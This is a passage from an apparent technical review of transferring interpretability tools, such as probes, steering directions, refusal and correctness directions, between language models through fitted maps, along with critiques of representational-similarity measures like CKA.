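The results mostly fit this account. Across more than 16,000 combinations of model pair, map and random draw, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for refusal and both correctness tests, and 0.45 for sentiment accuracy relative to the receiver's own probe. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 had an average recovery of 99%, while those below 0.8 averaged 4%. But no single coverage threshold works for every tool. With the general map, average coverage was similar for ARC (0.58) and TruthfulQA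 (0.64), but recovery was 16% for ARC and 77% for TruthfulQA.

The data needed to fit a map depends on the exact kind of representation a tool reads. The general data included 600 ARC questions but no candidate answers, and the correctness direction reads a question together with a candidate answer. Adding candidate answers for only ten questions per dataset raised ARC recovery from 16% to 43%. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough for an average recovery of 102%, although the weakest of 500 runs reached only 44%.

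Coverage explains differences between maps better than differences between pairs of models. With the general map, coverage was almost uncorrelated with how well a pair transferred refusal (−0.05). To choose a sender, Armstrong and colleagues instead put each sender's mapped representations into the receiver and measured how much the receiver's next-token predictions changed. Choosing the sender that changed them least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best choice in hindsight.

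The proposition assumes, rather than proves, that two models correspond linearly, and the researchers tested this assumption separately. A flexible nonlinear map explained only about 5 percentage points more of the variance than a linear one, and linear maps fitted to small neighbourhoods were no better than a single map for the whole space. But at middle depth the linear map explained only about half of the variance in the receiver's representations, and the proposition treats the rest as noise.

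### Why maps fail in new domains

Coverage could also explain results that seemed to show a deep division within language models. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted linear maps from five larger models to four smaller ones. They fitted each map on 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and tested it on 100 new questions from each dataset.

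They scored the maps by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the test domain's average, and negative for anything worse. Maps tested on the same domain they were fitted on averaged 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for GSM8K arithmetic. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA scored −3.83 on GSM8K, and maps fitted on GSM8K scored −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The same sharp drop occurred in all 20 pairs of models. The researchers conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of each model's space.

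Such low scores can arise simply because a map predicts the wrong domain's average. Suppose the receiver's representations are single numbers, averaging 0 for factual questions and 2 for arithmetic, with a variance of 1 in each domain. If a map fitted on factual questions can't interpret arithmetic, it might predict 0 every time. Its average squared error on arithmetic would then be 1 + 2² = 5, which gives an R² of 1 − 5/1 = −4.

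*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* tested this explanation on its 11 models and nine domains. At middle depth, maps fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. Maps fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47, almost as well as the single-domain maps did on their own domains. Leaving a domain out of the fitting data lowered the score on that domain to −0.62. Maps fitted to randomly shuffled pairs, which contain no correspondence between the models, scored −1.44, so a score around −2 isn't evidence of a conflict between domains.

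The two accounts are partly compatible. A linear map can treat perpendicular directions independently, so one map could work for several domains even if each occupied its own subspace. The later results show that a single map can capture the correspondence between two models, provided the fitting data include every domain, but they don't rule out separate subspaces.

*Thinking in Different Spaces* also tried to correct the smaller models' answers by blending in translated states from the larger ones. On questions that only the larger model had answered correctly, this fixed about 25% of the smaller model's answers in each domain. R² did not predict which pairs would do well (a correlation of −0.07 on TruthfulQA). Each pair's result was the best of 128 combinations of layers and strength. The shuffled-pair control tested how well the map fitted, but did not test whether the corrections depended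 on the translated content. Some wrong answers may have changed because the intervention disturbed the model. Blending in a random vector instead could have tested this.

### Whether the task prompts supply the concept

Adding task prompts improves coverage, but it also weakens the test. A map fitted on harmful and harmless instructions learns where the receiver places each group, so it will turn the sender's difference between the groups into something close to the receiver's, as long as the sender separates them at all. The two models could still be using different clues to tell the groups apart, as with the clusters of cats, dogs and trucks.

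Armstrong and colleagues therefore compared carried tools with tools built in the receiver from the same prompts. With labels, they built the receiver's tool in the usual way. Without labels, they used the direction along which the receiver's representations varied most. They used the receiver's ordinary answers to decide which end of that direction meant "correct", and the prompt categories to decide which end meant "harmful". For sentiment, they chose whichever orientation worked better.

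| Tool and prompts | Carried | Built in receiver without labels | Built in receiver with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 per class | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 points | −22.3 points | +1.6 points |

The sentiment row gives the difference in accuracy from the receiver's own probe, and the other rows give recovery.

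For refusal, the same 32 prompts are enough to build an effective direction in the receiver without the sender. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that carrying the direction saves no labelling, but argue that its success shows the mechanism corresponds in the two models. The 102% figure is weak support for that claim, because the task prompts already contain the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Similar prompts from other datasets contain the same contrast, so using them doesn't remove the problem.

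The researchers ran the mapped-random control only through the general map. The refusal prompts vary mainly in harmfulness, so a map fitted on them might push many unrelated directions towards refusal. Carrying random directions through that map would show whether it does.

The general map's 54% is better evidence of correspondence because its fitting data did not include the harmful instructions. Two other projects also fitted maps without harmful examples. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used only harmless tool-use prompts and report transferring directions linked to unsafe tool calls to larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Each pair of models came from a single family, and the team tuned the steering strength separately for each receiving model. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* describes using a map fitted on harmless data, from Wikipedia and two image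 collections, to transfer a safety direction into image and video generators.

The results for correctness and sentiment are harder to attribute to the task prompts alone. On ARC, the receiver's main direction of variation was worse than useless, while the carried direction had a recovery of 88%. The sender's labels must have contributed something that this method couldn't find in the receiver. The carried direction's advantage on TruthfulQA is much smaller, at 98% against 86%. Armstrong and colleagues say that carried tools outperform anything the receiver's unlabelled representations yield. But they tried only one way of building a tool without labels, and a better one might do as well as the carried tools.

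Even a direction that passes these tests may not represent the concept it is named after. Llama-3.2-1B's own correctness direction raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 30% to 73%, but lowered it on ARC from 37% to 34%. Such a small model seems unlikely to have reliable knowledge of common misconceptions but no usable sense of which science answers are right. The TruthfulQA direction may instead detect something easier, such as the cautious wording of many true answers. If both models represented that wording, the direction would transfer between them just as well as one that represented correctness.

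Random directions can't expose such a substitution, because they don't track wording either. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proposes a more demanding test for steering meant to correct a model's reasoning. It applies the steering to rules the model already handles well, and finds that the steering often pushes the model towards certain labels everywhere instead of repairing its reasoning. A comparable control for carried correctness directions would be to send directions for answer length, caution and tone through the same map and check whether they rank the answers equally well.

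## Shared information that is read but not acted on

A probe that works on two models shows that they contain the same information, but not that they use it in the same way. The probe reads recorded activations, so the receiver's later layers don't affect its score and might not use the information it detects.

To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to change its activations and see how the output changes. *Ablation* removes a direction from a representation. If w is a direction of length 1 and h is the representation, the model continues from h − (w·h)w, which has no component along w. If this changes more answers than removing a random direction does, the later layers were relying on something along w. In *steering*, researchers add a direction instead and check whether the output moves towards the concept.

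Removing a coordinate and steering can both mislead. Suppose a model records "written in French" in two coordinates, and its later layers read only the second. A probe on the first coordinate works perfectly, and removing that coordinate changes nothing, although the model does use the concept. Steering can make an unused concept look used, because a strong push may create activations that the model never produces by itself, and the later layers may respond to these in ways they normally don't.

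### A probe for correct answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main tests used the 14 smaller models. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and the commonsense test HellaSwag. For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the model would answer a problem correctly. They then applied the probe to a second model's activations to predict that model's success.

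The transferred probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 55% with shuffled labels. A better baseline is to always guess each model's more common outcome, which is right 62.9% of the time. The probes beat this baseline in 78 of 91 pairs of models, but the average margin across all pairs was only about 3 percentage points.

A much cruder signal could produce such a small gain. If models generally do worse on one benchmark than another, a probe that detects only the type of problem, and nothing about individual answers, will beat the majority guess. Accuracy on each benchmark would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the overall figure.

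It is also unclear how the probes were transferred between models. A linear probe has one weight for each dimension, and the models have different widths, but the paper describes neither a map between them nor a way of reducing them to a common size. Even models of equal width would need a map. Without these details, we can't tell how much of the 66% comes from the models and how much from the procedure.

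### Removing what the probe reads

Usama and Chang next removed the subspace that best predicted correctness and counted how many answers changed. Their first test used the only five problems that all 14 models had solved, which gave at most 70 answers. Of these, 1.5% changed, or about one answer.

A second test used problems that at least 10 of the 14 models had solved. Usama and Chang tested each of eight models on 60 to 100 of these problems that it had answered correctly. Between 3% and 7% of the answers changed, averaging 5.5%. They conclude that correctness is "epiphenomenal", meaning the models share the information but hardly use it to produce their answers.

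The paper doesn't report removing a random subspace as a control, so the 5.5% could be a small but specific effect or the result of any disturbance of that size. The choice of problems probably also kept the figure low, since answers that most models get right are likely to be hard to change. Zeroing a single attention head did change up to 63% of a model's answers on 30 problems, but Usama and Chang note that this disrupts far more than information about correctness.

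A more basic problem is that the test measured whether the model's answer changed. A model can choose an answer without a signal of whether it is likely to be right. It might instead use that signal to decide whether to hedge, check its work or decline to answer. The test would not count any of these as a changed answer, so it could miss the most natural uses of the information.

### Similarity before and after the decision

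Usama and Chang also compared the models using CKA. They split each model at the layer where a correctness probe first beat chance. Average similarity was 0.875 in the "pre-decision" layers before the split and 0.274 in the "post-decision" layers after it. They infer that the models encode a problem in similar ways but work out their answers differently.

The division marks where a probe can first read correctness, which may not be where the model settles on an answer. A low CKA score also doesn't prove that the information is used differently, because the score falls when representations differ in ways that later layers ignore. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 0.917 for deep layers without explaining how this fits with the figure of 0.274.

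The score of 0.875 before the division is also hard to interpret. Untrained models had an average similarity of 0.864 to one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so the architecture can produce a score close to 0.875 without any learning. Usama and Chang conclude that a large part of the similarity comes from shared architecture.

Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike, as measured by CKA, on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), a pattern they link to reasoning. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and on HellaSwag the difference was negligible. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they call this a post-hoc explanation that needs independent testing. The paper doesn't give separate probe or ablation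 results for mathematics, so it doesn't establish whether models use shared information more there.

### Directions between a probe and a steering vector

Ablation and steering tests often use the direction a probe found. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this is the right direction to change in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They studied truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews.

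They compared a continuous family of directions. Let Δμ be the difference between the average representations of the two classes, such as true and false answers. Let Σ be the covariance within the classes, which records how widely examples of the same class spread in each direction. The family is

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix and each direction is rescaled to length 1. When λ is small, the formula favours directions in which each class is compact, which helps a probe separate the classes. When λ is very large, the spread no longer matters and w(λ) becomes the difference between the averages, the usual steering vector.

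Suppose Δμ is (4, 2) and the variance within each class is 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The table lists three directions from the family. The AUROC measures how well each direction separates examples with the concept from examples without it, assuming both classes are normally distributed. The last column gives how much of a step in each direction lies along Δμ.

| λ | Direction, before rescaling | AUROC as a probe | Share of the step along Δμ |
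|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 8) | 0.94 | 55% |
| 14 | (1, 1) | 0.85 | 95% |
| Very large | (2, 1) | 0.81 | 100% |

The best probe gives little weight to the first axis because examples vary so much along it, even though the classes differ more along that axis than along the second. If the later layers respond to the difference between the classes, much of a push along the probe's direction has little effect on them.

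A fair comparison also has to control how strongly each direction disturbs the model. Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect of steering on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia as

K = average of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are a token's probabilities before and after steering, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. They tried six strengths for each direction and estimated its effect at the same small value of K. The values they chose, between 0.0013 and 0.0028, are roughly what results when a 50–50 choice between two tokens becomes 53–47. This prevents a direction from winning just by disturbing the model more, at least on neutral text. Two directions with equal K could still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

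In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had 21–64% of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two did 27–56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, that advantage shrank in Qwen and vanished in the other two models, but the gap between the best probe and the best steering direction remained. The gap also appeared in 59 of 60 combinations when they tested different layers.

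The clearest example is Gemma, whose Δμ was a poor probe (AUROC 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment) but still steered the model.

These results weaken the inference from a failed ablation. In the example above, removing the probe's direction (1, 8) leaves 83% of the length of the difference between the classes, so later layers could still respond to most of it. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, so removing one would leave about 89–97% of Δμ's length. The same may have happened when Usama and Chang removed their correctness subspace. Training a new probe on the altered activations would help to check this. If it could still predict correctness, the ablation had not removed the information.

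### Carrying both roles across model families

Sadeghi and Becker then transferred probes and steering directions between the three models, using one transport rule for the probes and another for the directions. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, none chosen as examples of the concepts. Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave 12 comparisons.

The carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiver's own probe. The carried steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiver's own Δμ. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the steering directions kept a smaller share than the probes. This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 11 suggests.

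Before the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker defined at least 80% as strong sharing and below 50% as weak sharing. By these criteria, only one comparison showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering. Two sentiment comparisons showed strong sharing for both, and the other nine were inconclusive. All 12 comparisons use the same three models, so an oddity in one model affects eight comparisons.

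Part of the gap comes from the scale of AUROC, which can't rise above 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of its separation between the classes still scores about 0.90, keeping 84% of its above-chance performance. Measured by separation instead, the carried probes kept 65–79% of their performance and did better than steering in nine comparisons, including all six for truthfulness.

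Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps rather than from a difference between the models. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the receiver's representations on new neutral text but only 13–47% on the concept texts.

A carried direction can also steer the receiving model without resembling that model's own direction. When Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment directions into Gemma, their cosines with Gemma's own Δμ were −0.17 and −0.02, yet they kept 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's Δμ. Most of Gemma's Δμ apparently lies in directions unrelated to sentiment. Comparing the vectors alone would therefore not have shown that the transfer worked.

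### Steering towards "I don't know"

A third concept tests use better than counting changed answers does. Sadeghi and Becker gave the models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and let them reply "I don't know". They built a direction that points from questions a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts to questions it never answered correctly, then steered the models along it, towards "unknown".

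On uncertain errors, where the model gave a wrong answer that it seldom repeated, steering raised abstention by 44 percentage points for Llama, 30 for Qwen and 18 for Gemma. Steering along random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. On errors that the models repeated consistently, abstention rose by only 2 to 5 points.

Steering rarely corrected errors. Even when one of the model's other attempts had been right, only 3–11% of errors became correct, about the same as with random directions. So a direction related to whether the model can answer changed whether it answered, but had little effect on which answer it gave. An ablation test that counted only changes from one answer to another could have missed this effect.

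However, this result partly follows from how the direction was constructed. Abstentions made up 68–92% of the examples without a correct answer, so the direction mostly separated questions the model was about to decline from those it would answer correctly. It may represent the upcoming refusal more than the model's lack of knowledge.

When transferred between models, probes for this concept kept 89–96% of their above-chance performance, but steering directions increased abstention by only 30–79% as much as the receiving model's own direction did. These percentages may overstate how well steering transfers, since Llama's direction raised abstention in Qwen by 12 points, only 3 more than a random direction did.

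### A steering direction carried to much larger models

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, got stronger steering transfer with a direction that makes reasoning models check their work less. The direction came from Qwen3 1.7B and an explainer trained on its activations. One part of the explainer describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt. In each description, he replaced the prediction of what came next with a prediction that the solution would continue. He then rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions and averaged the differences to get the direction.

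He then mapped this direction into Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters using affine maps, and added it at paragraph breaks while the models reasoned. The table gives the reduction in generated tokens. Starred results come from development questions, and the others from 400 questions in MATH, a set of competition-style problems.

| Direction added | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
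| Edited direction from 1.7B, carried | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Receiver's own difference of averages | 26.7% | 25.9% | not tested |
| Difference of averages from 1.7B, carried | 22.0% | 30.6%* | not tested |
| Random direction from 1.7B, carried | −6.6% | −7.2% | −3.5%* |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the outputs longer, so the maps alone don't explain the savings. The similar savings across model sizes are less informative, because Vitenko tuned the strength for each model, choosing the acceptable setting whose saving on development questions was closest to the 1.7B model's.

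The carried direction also did better than the larger models' own differences of averages, but he built the two kinds of direction differently, so this isn't a recovery above 100%. The comparison is fairer in the 8B column, where the carried difference of averages saved 22.0% and the receiver's own saved 26.7%, a recovery of 82%.

Accuracy on the MATH questions fell by less than one point in the larger models, which were already right at least 97.8% of the time. On harder competition problems, it fell by 3.2 to 5.6 points. The direction seems to suppress useful checks as well as needless ones. In the 1.7B model, a probe could predict at each paragraph break whether a useful check was about to begin, with an AUROC of 0.84. But pausing the steering when the probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than pausing at random.

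The small model's explainer worked only partly for reading the larger models. Vitenko mapped their activations into the 1.7B model's space, described them in words, rebuilt them from the descriptions and mapped them back. This recovered 33% of the variance for the 8B model and 39% for the 30B model, compared with 63% for the 1.7B model's own activations. The maps alone recovered 58% and 69%, so most of the loss came from converting the activations to words and back.

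The descriptions were also mostly about the text. Starting from the *small* model's activations for the same text gave almost the same recovery, 32% and 37%. The descriptions only weakly reflected differences between the small and large models in how likely they were to express doubt next, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. Vitenko did not test the explainer on the 235B model.

### Why the studies differ

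Reading transferred better in one transfer study and steering in the other, but the two studies tested both tools differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Sadeghi and Becker | Vitenko |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three families, 8 to 12 billion parameters | One family, 1.7 to 235 billion parameters |
| Text used to fit the steering maps | Wikipedia | Web pages and the models' own reasoning |
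| Strength of steering | Fixed side effect | Tuned for each receiver |
| Reading task | Separate two classes | Describe a whole activation in words |

Differences between the reading tasks explain much of the apparent conflict. A map can be accurate enough for a yes-or-no probe but not for a description in words. The probe needs only a single score that puts most examples in the right order, so it can tolerate a good deal of error in the map. A description has to capture many properties at once, including those that distinguish the larger model from the smaller one.

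Steering lies somewhere between them. It needs only one direction, but errors in the map point part of the steering vector the wrong way. For a fixed level of side effects, this leaves a weaker push in the intended direction. Tuning the strength can make up for some of the loss, as long as the misdirected part doesn't do too much damage.

The fitting data probably matter too. Vitenko's maps were fitted on reasoning text, including activations at paragraph breaks, where he later added the direction. Sadeghi and Becker's maps were fitted only on Wikipedia sentences. Fitting data also made a large difference to the correctness direction that Armstrong and colleagues carried between models.

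How well steering transfers also seems to depend on the concept. With the same models and maps, Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment directions kept 65–93% of their steering effect and their truthfulness directions kept 44–69%, a difference that model family can't explain. The maps also fitted the sentiment texts better, which suggests that the concept matters partly because it affects how well the map fits. Doubt in a reasoning model may transfer even more easily, because it often depends on whether the next paragraph begins with a word such as "Wait".

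The role of model family is harder to isolate. The Qwen3 models share a tokenizer and probably much of their training, but Vitenko tested no other family. A researcher could test the role of family directly by transferring both a yes-or-no probe for upcoming doubt and a steering direction for the same concept between Qwen3 models, with the side effect held fixed. If the probe still kept more of its performance than the steering direction, differences between model families could not be the only reason that steering transfers less well.

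## Whether matching structure means matching concepts

The transfers in the previous sections all depended on a fitted map, which can create a match between networks that have little in common. To give the map less freedom, researchers have replaced it with a fixed recipe, fitted it without saying which inputs correspond, restricted it to a rotation, or dropped it and compared distances directly. These methods test whether two networks arrange their inputs in the same shape. Philosophers had already argued about whether having the same shape would mean having the same meaning.

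### Describing an input by its anchors

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues avoid fitting a map between networks. They give both networks the same set of inputs, called anchors. They then describe any other input by the cosine similarity between its representation and each anchor's representation in the same network. Cosine similarity depends only on angles, so rotating a network's space or scaling it evenly leaves the description unchanged.

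Suppose that two networks represent four pictures as follows, with the first three as anchors:

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (anchor) | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) |
| Horse (anchor) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Truck (anchor) | (−3, 4) | (−8, −6) |
| Dog | (4, 3) | (−6, 8) |

The dog's coordinates differ between the two networks, but its similarities to the cat, horse and truck are (0.96, 0.8, 0) in both, because B's space is A's rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in scale. Later layers trained on A's relative representations could therefore use B's without a stitching layer. If B had instead doubled only the first axis of A's space, the dog's similarities in B would be (0.97, 0.94, −0.58) and would no longer match A's.

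The method has no fitted parameters, but someone must still know which anchor in one network corresponds to which in the other. Maiorca calls this knowledge "correspondence" and treats it as what makes arbitrary coordinate systems comparable. If someone swapped the cat and truck anchors in network B only, the dog's similarities to the anchors there would become (0, 0.8, 0.96). The number of anchors also matters, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, very different inputs can have the same similarities to three anchors. Moschella and colleagues leave open how best to choose anchors.

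### Translating between text encoders without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one text encoder's embeddings into another's without using embeddings of the same text from both. A text encoder is a model that turns a whole text into one vector, called an embedding. Each encoder has a small adapter that converts its embeddings into inputs for a translator shared by all the encoders, and another that converts the translator's outputs into that encoder's embeddings.

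Training combines four objectives:

- *Adversarial loss*: a separate network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- *Reconstruction*: an embedding sent through the translator and back to its own encoder's space should return unchanged.
- *Cycle consistency*: an embedding translated into the other encoder's space and back should also return unchanged.
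- *Vector space preservation*: two embeddings should be as similar after translation as they were before.

These only require the translated embeddings to resemble the target encoder's as a group and to keep their arrangement. They don't specify which target embedding is the correct translation of each source embedding.

Jha and colleagues then checked the translations against the true pairs. They trained on texts from Natural Questions, a collection built around search queries, and tested on 65,536 texts from the same collection, in batches of 8,192. In one test, they translated into the space of the GTR encoder, and the correct text was the closest match 99% of the time.

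| Method | Average cosine with the true embedding | Correct text ranked first | Average rank of the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Naive baseline | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |

Optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points with the smallest total distance between them, reached an average cosine similarity of 0.70 but almost never found the right text. A high average cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that a translation is correct, probably because all of an encoder's embeddings point partly in the same direction.

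The cluster argument can't explain vec2vec's result. If the translator had only matched 100 equally common topics, it couldn't have distinguished each text from about 80 others on the same topic, and the correct one would have ranked first about 1% of the time. The training labels can't have created the pairing either, as they did when Smith and colleagues made a stitch map every digit to the next. The two encoders must arrange texts in similar shapes that are irregular enough for only one pairing to fit well.

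The result is limited as evidence about concepts. The translator is nonlinear, so its success doesn't show how simply the two spaces are related. It also works on finished embeddings, and encoders are usually trained to place similar texts close together. The layers inside a language model aren't directly trained to do this.

### A rotation tested on new words

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, kept the pairs but allowed the map only to rotate or reflect. They also compared how directions inside a model affect its output, which brings the test closer to the standard of same use. For each word, they calculated a direction at a chosen layer:

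1. Measure how much each coordinate of the final layer changes when each coordinate of the chosen layer changes slightly, and average over many texts. This gives a matrix J.
2. Take the vector u that the model uses to score the word as a possible next token.
3. Calculate v = Jᵀu. To a first approximation, this is the direction at the chosen layer that raises the word's score fastest.

A rotation in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million free parameters, half as many as a linear map. It is stricter than a linear map only because it preserves lengths and angles, and its fit can still mislead. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Murphy and Brostow's rotations scored 0.77 on correctly paired words in late layers, and still scored 0.40 on randomly paired words.

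The important test is therefore on words left out of the fitting. The researchers used 17 language models from five families, which gave 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. They fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others with different stems. They also looked beyond the target word. Pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared the changes in 2,499 other words with the changes that the receiver's own direction produced. The table gives the rank correlations:

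| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map between output vectors u | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation kept 92% of the linear map's correlation, and most of the remainder came from stretching individual axes. The rotation also did better than an unrestricted linear map fitted only on the output vectors, the kind of data Lee and colleagues used for their maps. The shared structure must therefore include something about how the models' layers act on a direction, not just how the models score words at the end.

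Murphy and Brostow also explain why the angles within one model are meaningful. As the first section showed, a layer could be rewritten in any coordinates if the next layer only multiplied by a matrix. But transformers first rescale the residual stream, typically to a fixed length, and only rotations and uniform scaling are compatible with this step. Rescaling therefore fixes the angles inside each model, but it doesn't explain why two models would have the same angles. When the researchers replaced the rescaling with a different operation in a small image model, the rotation's share of the linear map's effect did not fall.

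### From words to pictures

Murphy and Brostow next transferred word directions into models that process images, including Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. They showed it two photographs of a dog side by side, took an "elephant minus dog" direction from a language model, rotated it, and added it to one half only. Across 24 such swaps and four language models, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone 92% of the time. The rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL's own direction and 0% with rotations fitted on shuffled words.

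Some of this effect is a push towards a particular answer regardless of the picture. On plain grey images, a direction of the same kind still produced the new object's name 26% of the time. Qwen3-VL was also trained on pictures paired with text, so its training had already linked the two.

Another test used 19 image classifiers that had never seen text and had learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on some of the class names and tested them on 120 others. In all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, transferred directions worked on average both ways, but much more weakly than the receiving model's own. A language model's direction raised the target class's score by 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did, and transfer from classifier to language model reached 20%. The best linear maps reached only 27% and 23%,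 so restricting the maps to rotations was not the main reason transfer was weak.

About two thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes. The target ranked above all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. So a direction for one breed of dog may represent mostly "dog" and only a little of the breed. If sharing a concept means responding in the same way, the two models would share the broader concept more clearly than the narrower one. Self-supervised image models did not align at all in this test, although their activations aligned with those of language models.

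### Real sentences and scrambled ones

Two language models might arrange words similarly only because both have learned which words tend to occur together. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested this in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, without fitting a map. They put about 300 words into six short templates, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving" followed by the word, and used CKA to compare how 23 base models arranged them. The models came from six families and had 0.4 to 32 billion parameters.

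They then compared these scores with those from three other conditions. In one, they shuffled all the words of the templates, which kept the tokens but destroyed the sense. In the other two, they compared the language models with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single vector based on the words near it. Agreement between language models was highest with real sentences at every depth, and the gap between real and scrambled text grew in deeper layers. The effect size was above 0.82 for each comparison, so a randomly chosen score from real sentences was higher than one from the other condition at least 91% of the time.

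This is good evidence that the agreement involves context, but weaker evidence that statistics of word use don't explain it. Language models learn far more detailed statistics than the simple co-occurrence that Word2Vec and GloVe capture, and two models could share those statistics without sharing anything deeper. Scrambled text is also unlike most training data, so the models may respond to it less predictably. Murphy and Brostow used a different method to remove the influence of co-occurrence counts and GloVe vectors from their own comparison, and CKA between language models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72.

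Hu and colleagues also studied how a word's representation shifts when its context changes. They measured this shift for about 1,000 words, moving each from a neutral template to a more specific one. To predict a word's shift in a second model, they averaged the shifts of other words in that model, weighting each by how similar the two words' shifts were in the first model. This works much like relative representations, with 80% of the words as anchors. The predictions for the remaining 20% were consistently better than those made with shuffled weights. The models therefore agree to some extent on how context changes a word's representation, as well as on its starting position.

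### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim about such agreement. It proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they process different kinds of data. Its main evidence is that more capable language models arrange captions more similarly to how vision models arrange the matching pictures. The hypothesis allows for some change of coordinates. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that researchers usually disregard differences in shift, scale and rotation, so the strength of the claim depends partly on which of these differences they disregard.

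*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can appear more similar for two reasons unrelated to what they learned.

Width affects CKA scores because unrelated representations don't score zero when the number of dimensions is large compared with the number of inputs. For pure noise that varies equally in every direction, CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the number of dimensions in each network and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 of each, two unrelated networks would score about 0.5. Real activations vary unevenly, so their baseline differs, but it still tends to rise with width.

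The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers that could produce a high score, while two 12-layer models have 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both using random shuffles:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
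2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Find the highest score again, and repeat for many shuffles.
4. Set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
5. Calculate (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

If the original score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. A perfect score remains 1.

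They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. They compared CKA with *mutual nearest neighbours*, which finds the ten inputs closest to each input in both models and counts how many are the same. Its chance level is only about 1% here, whatever the models' width. The table shows how strongly each measure rose with the language model's capability:

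| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

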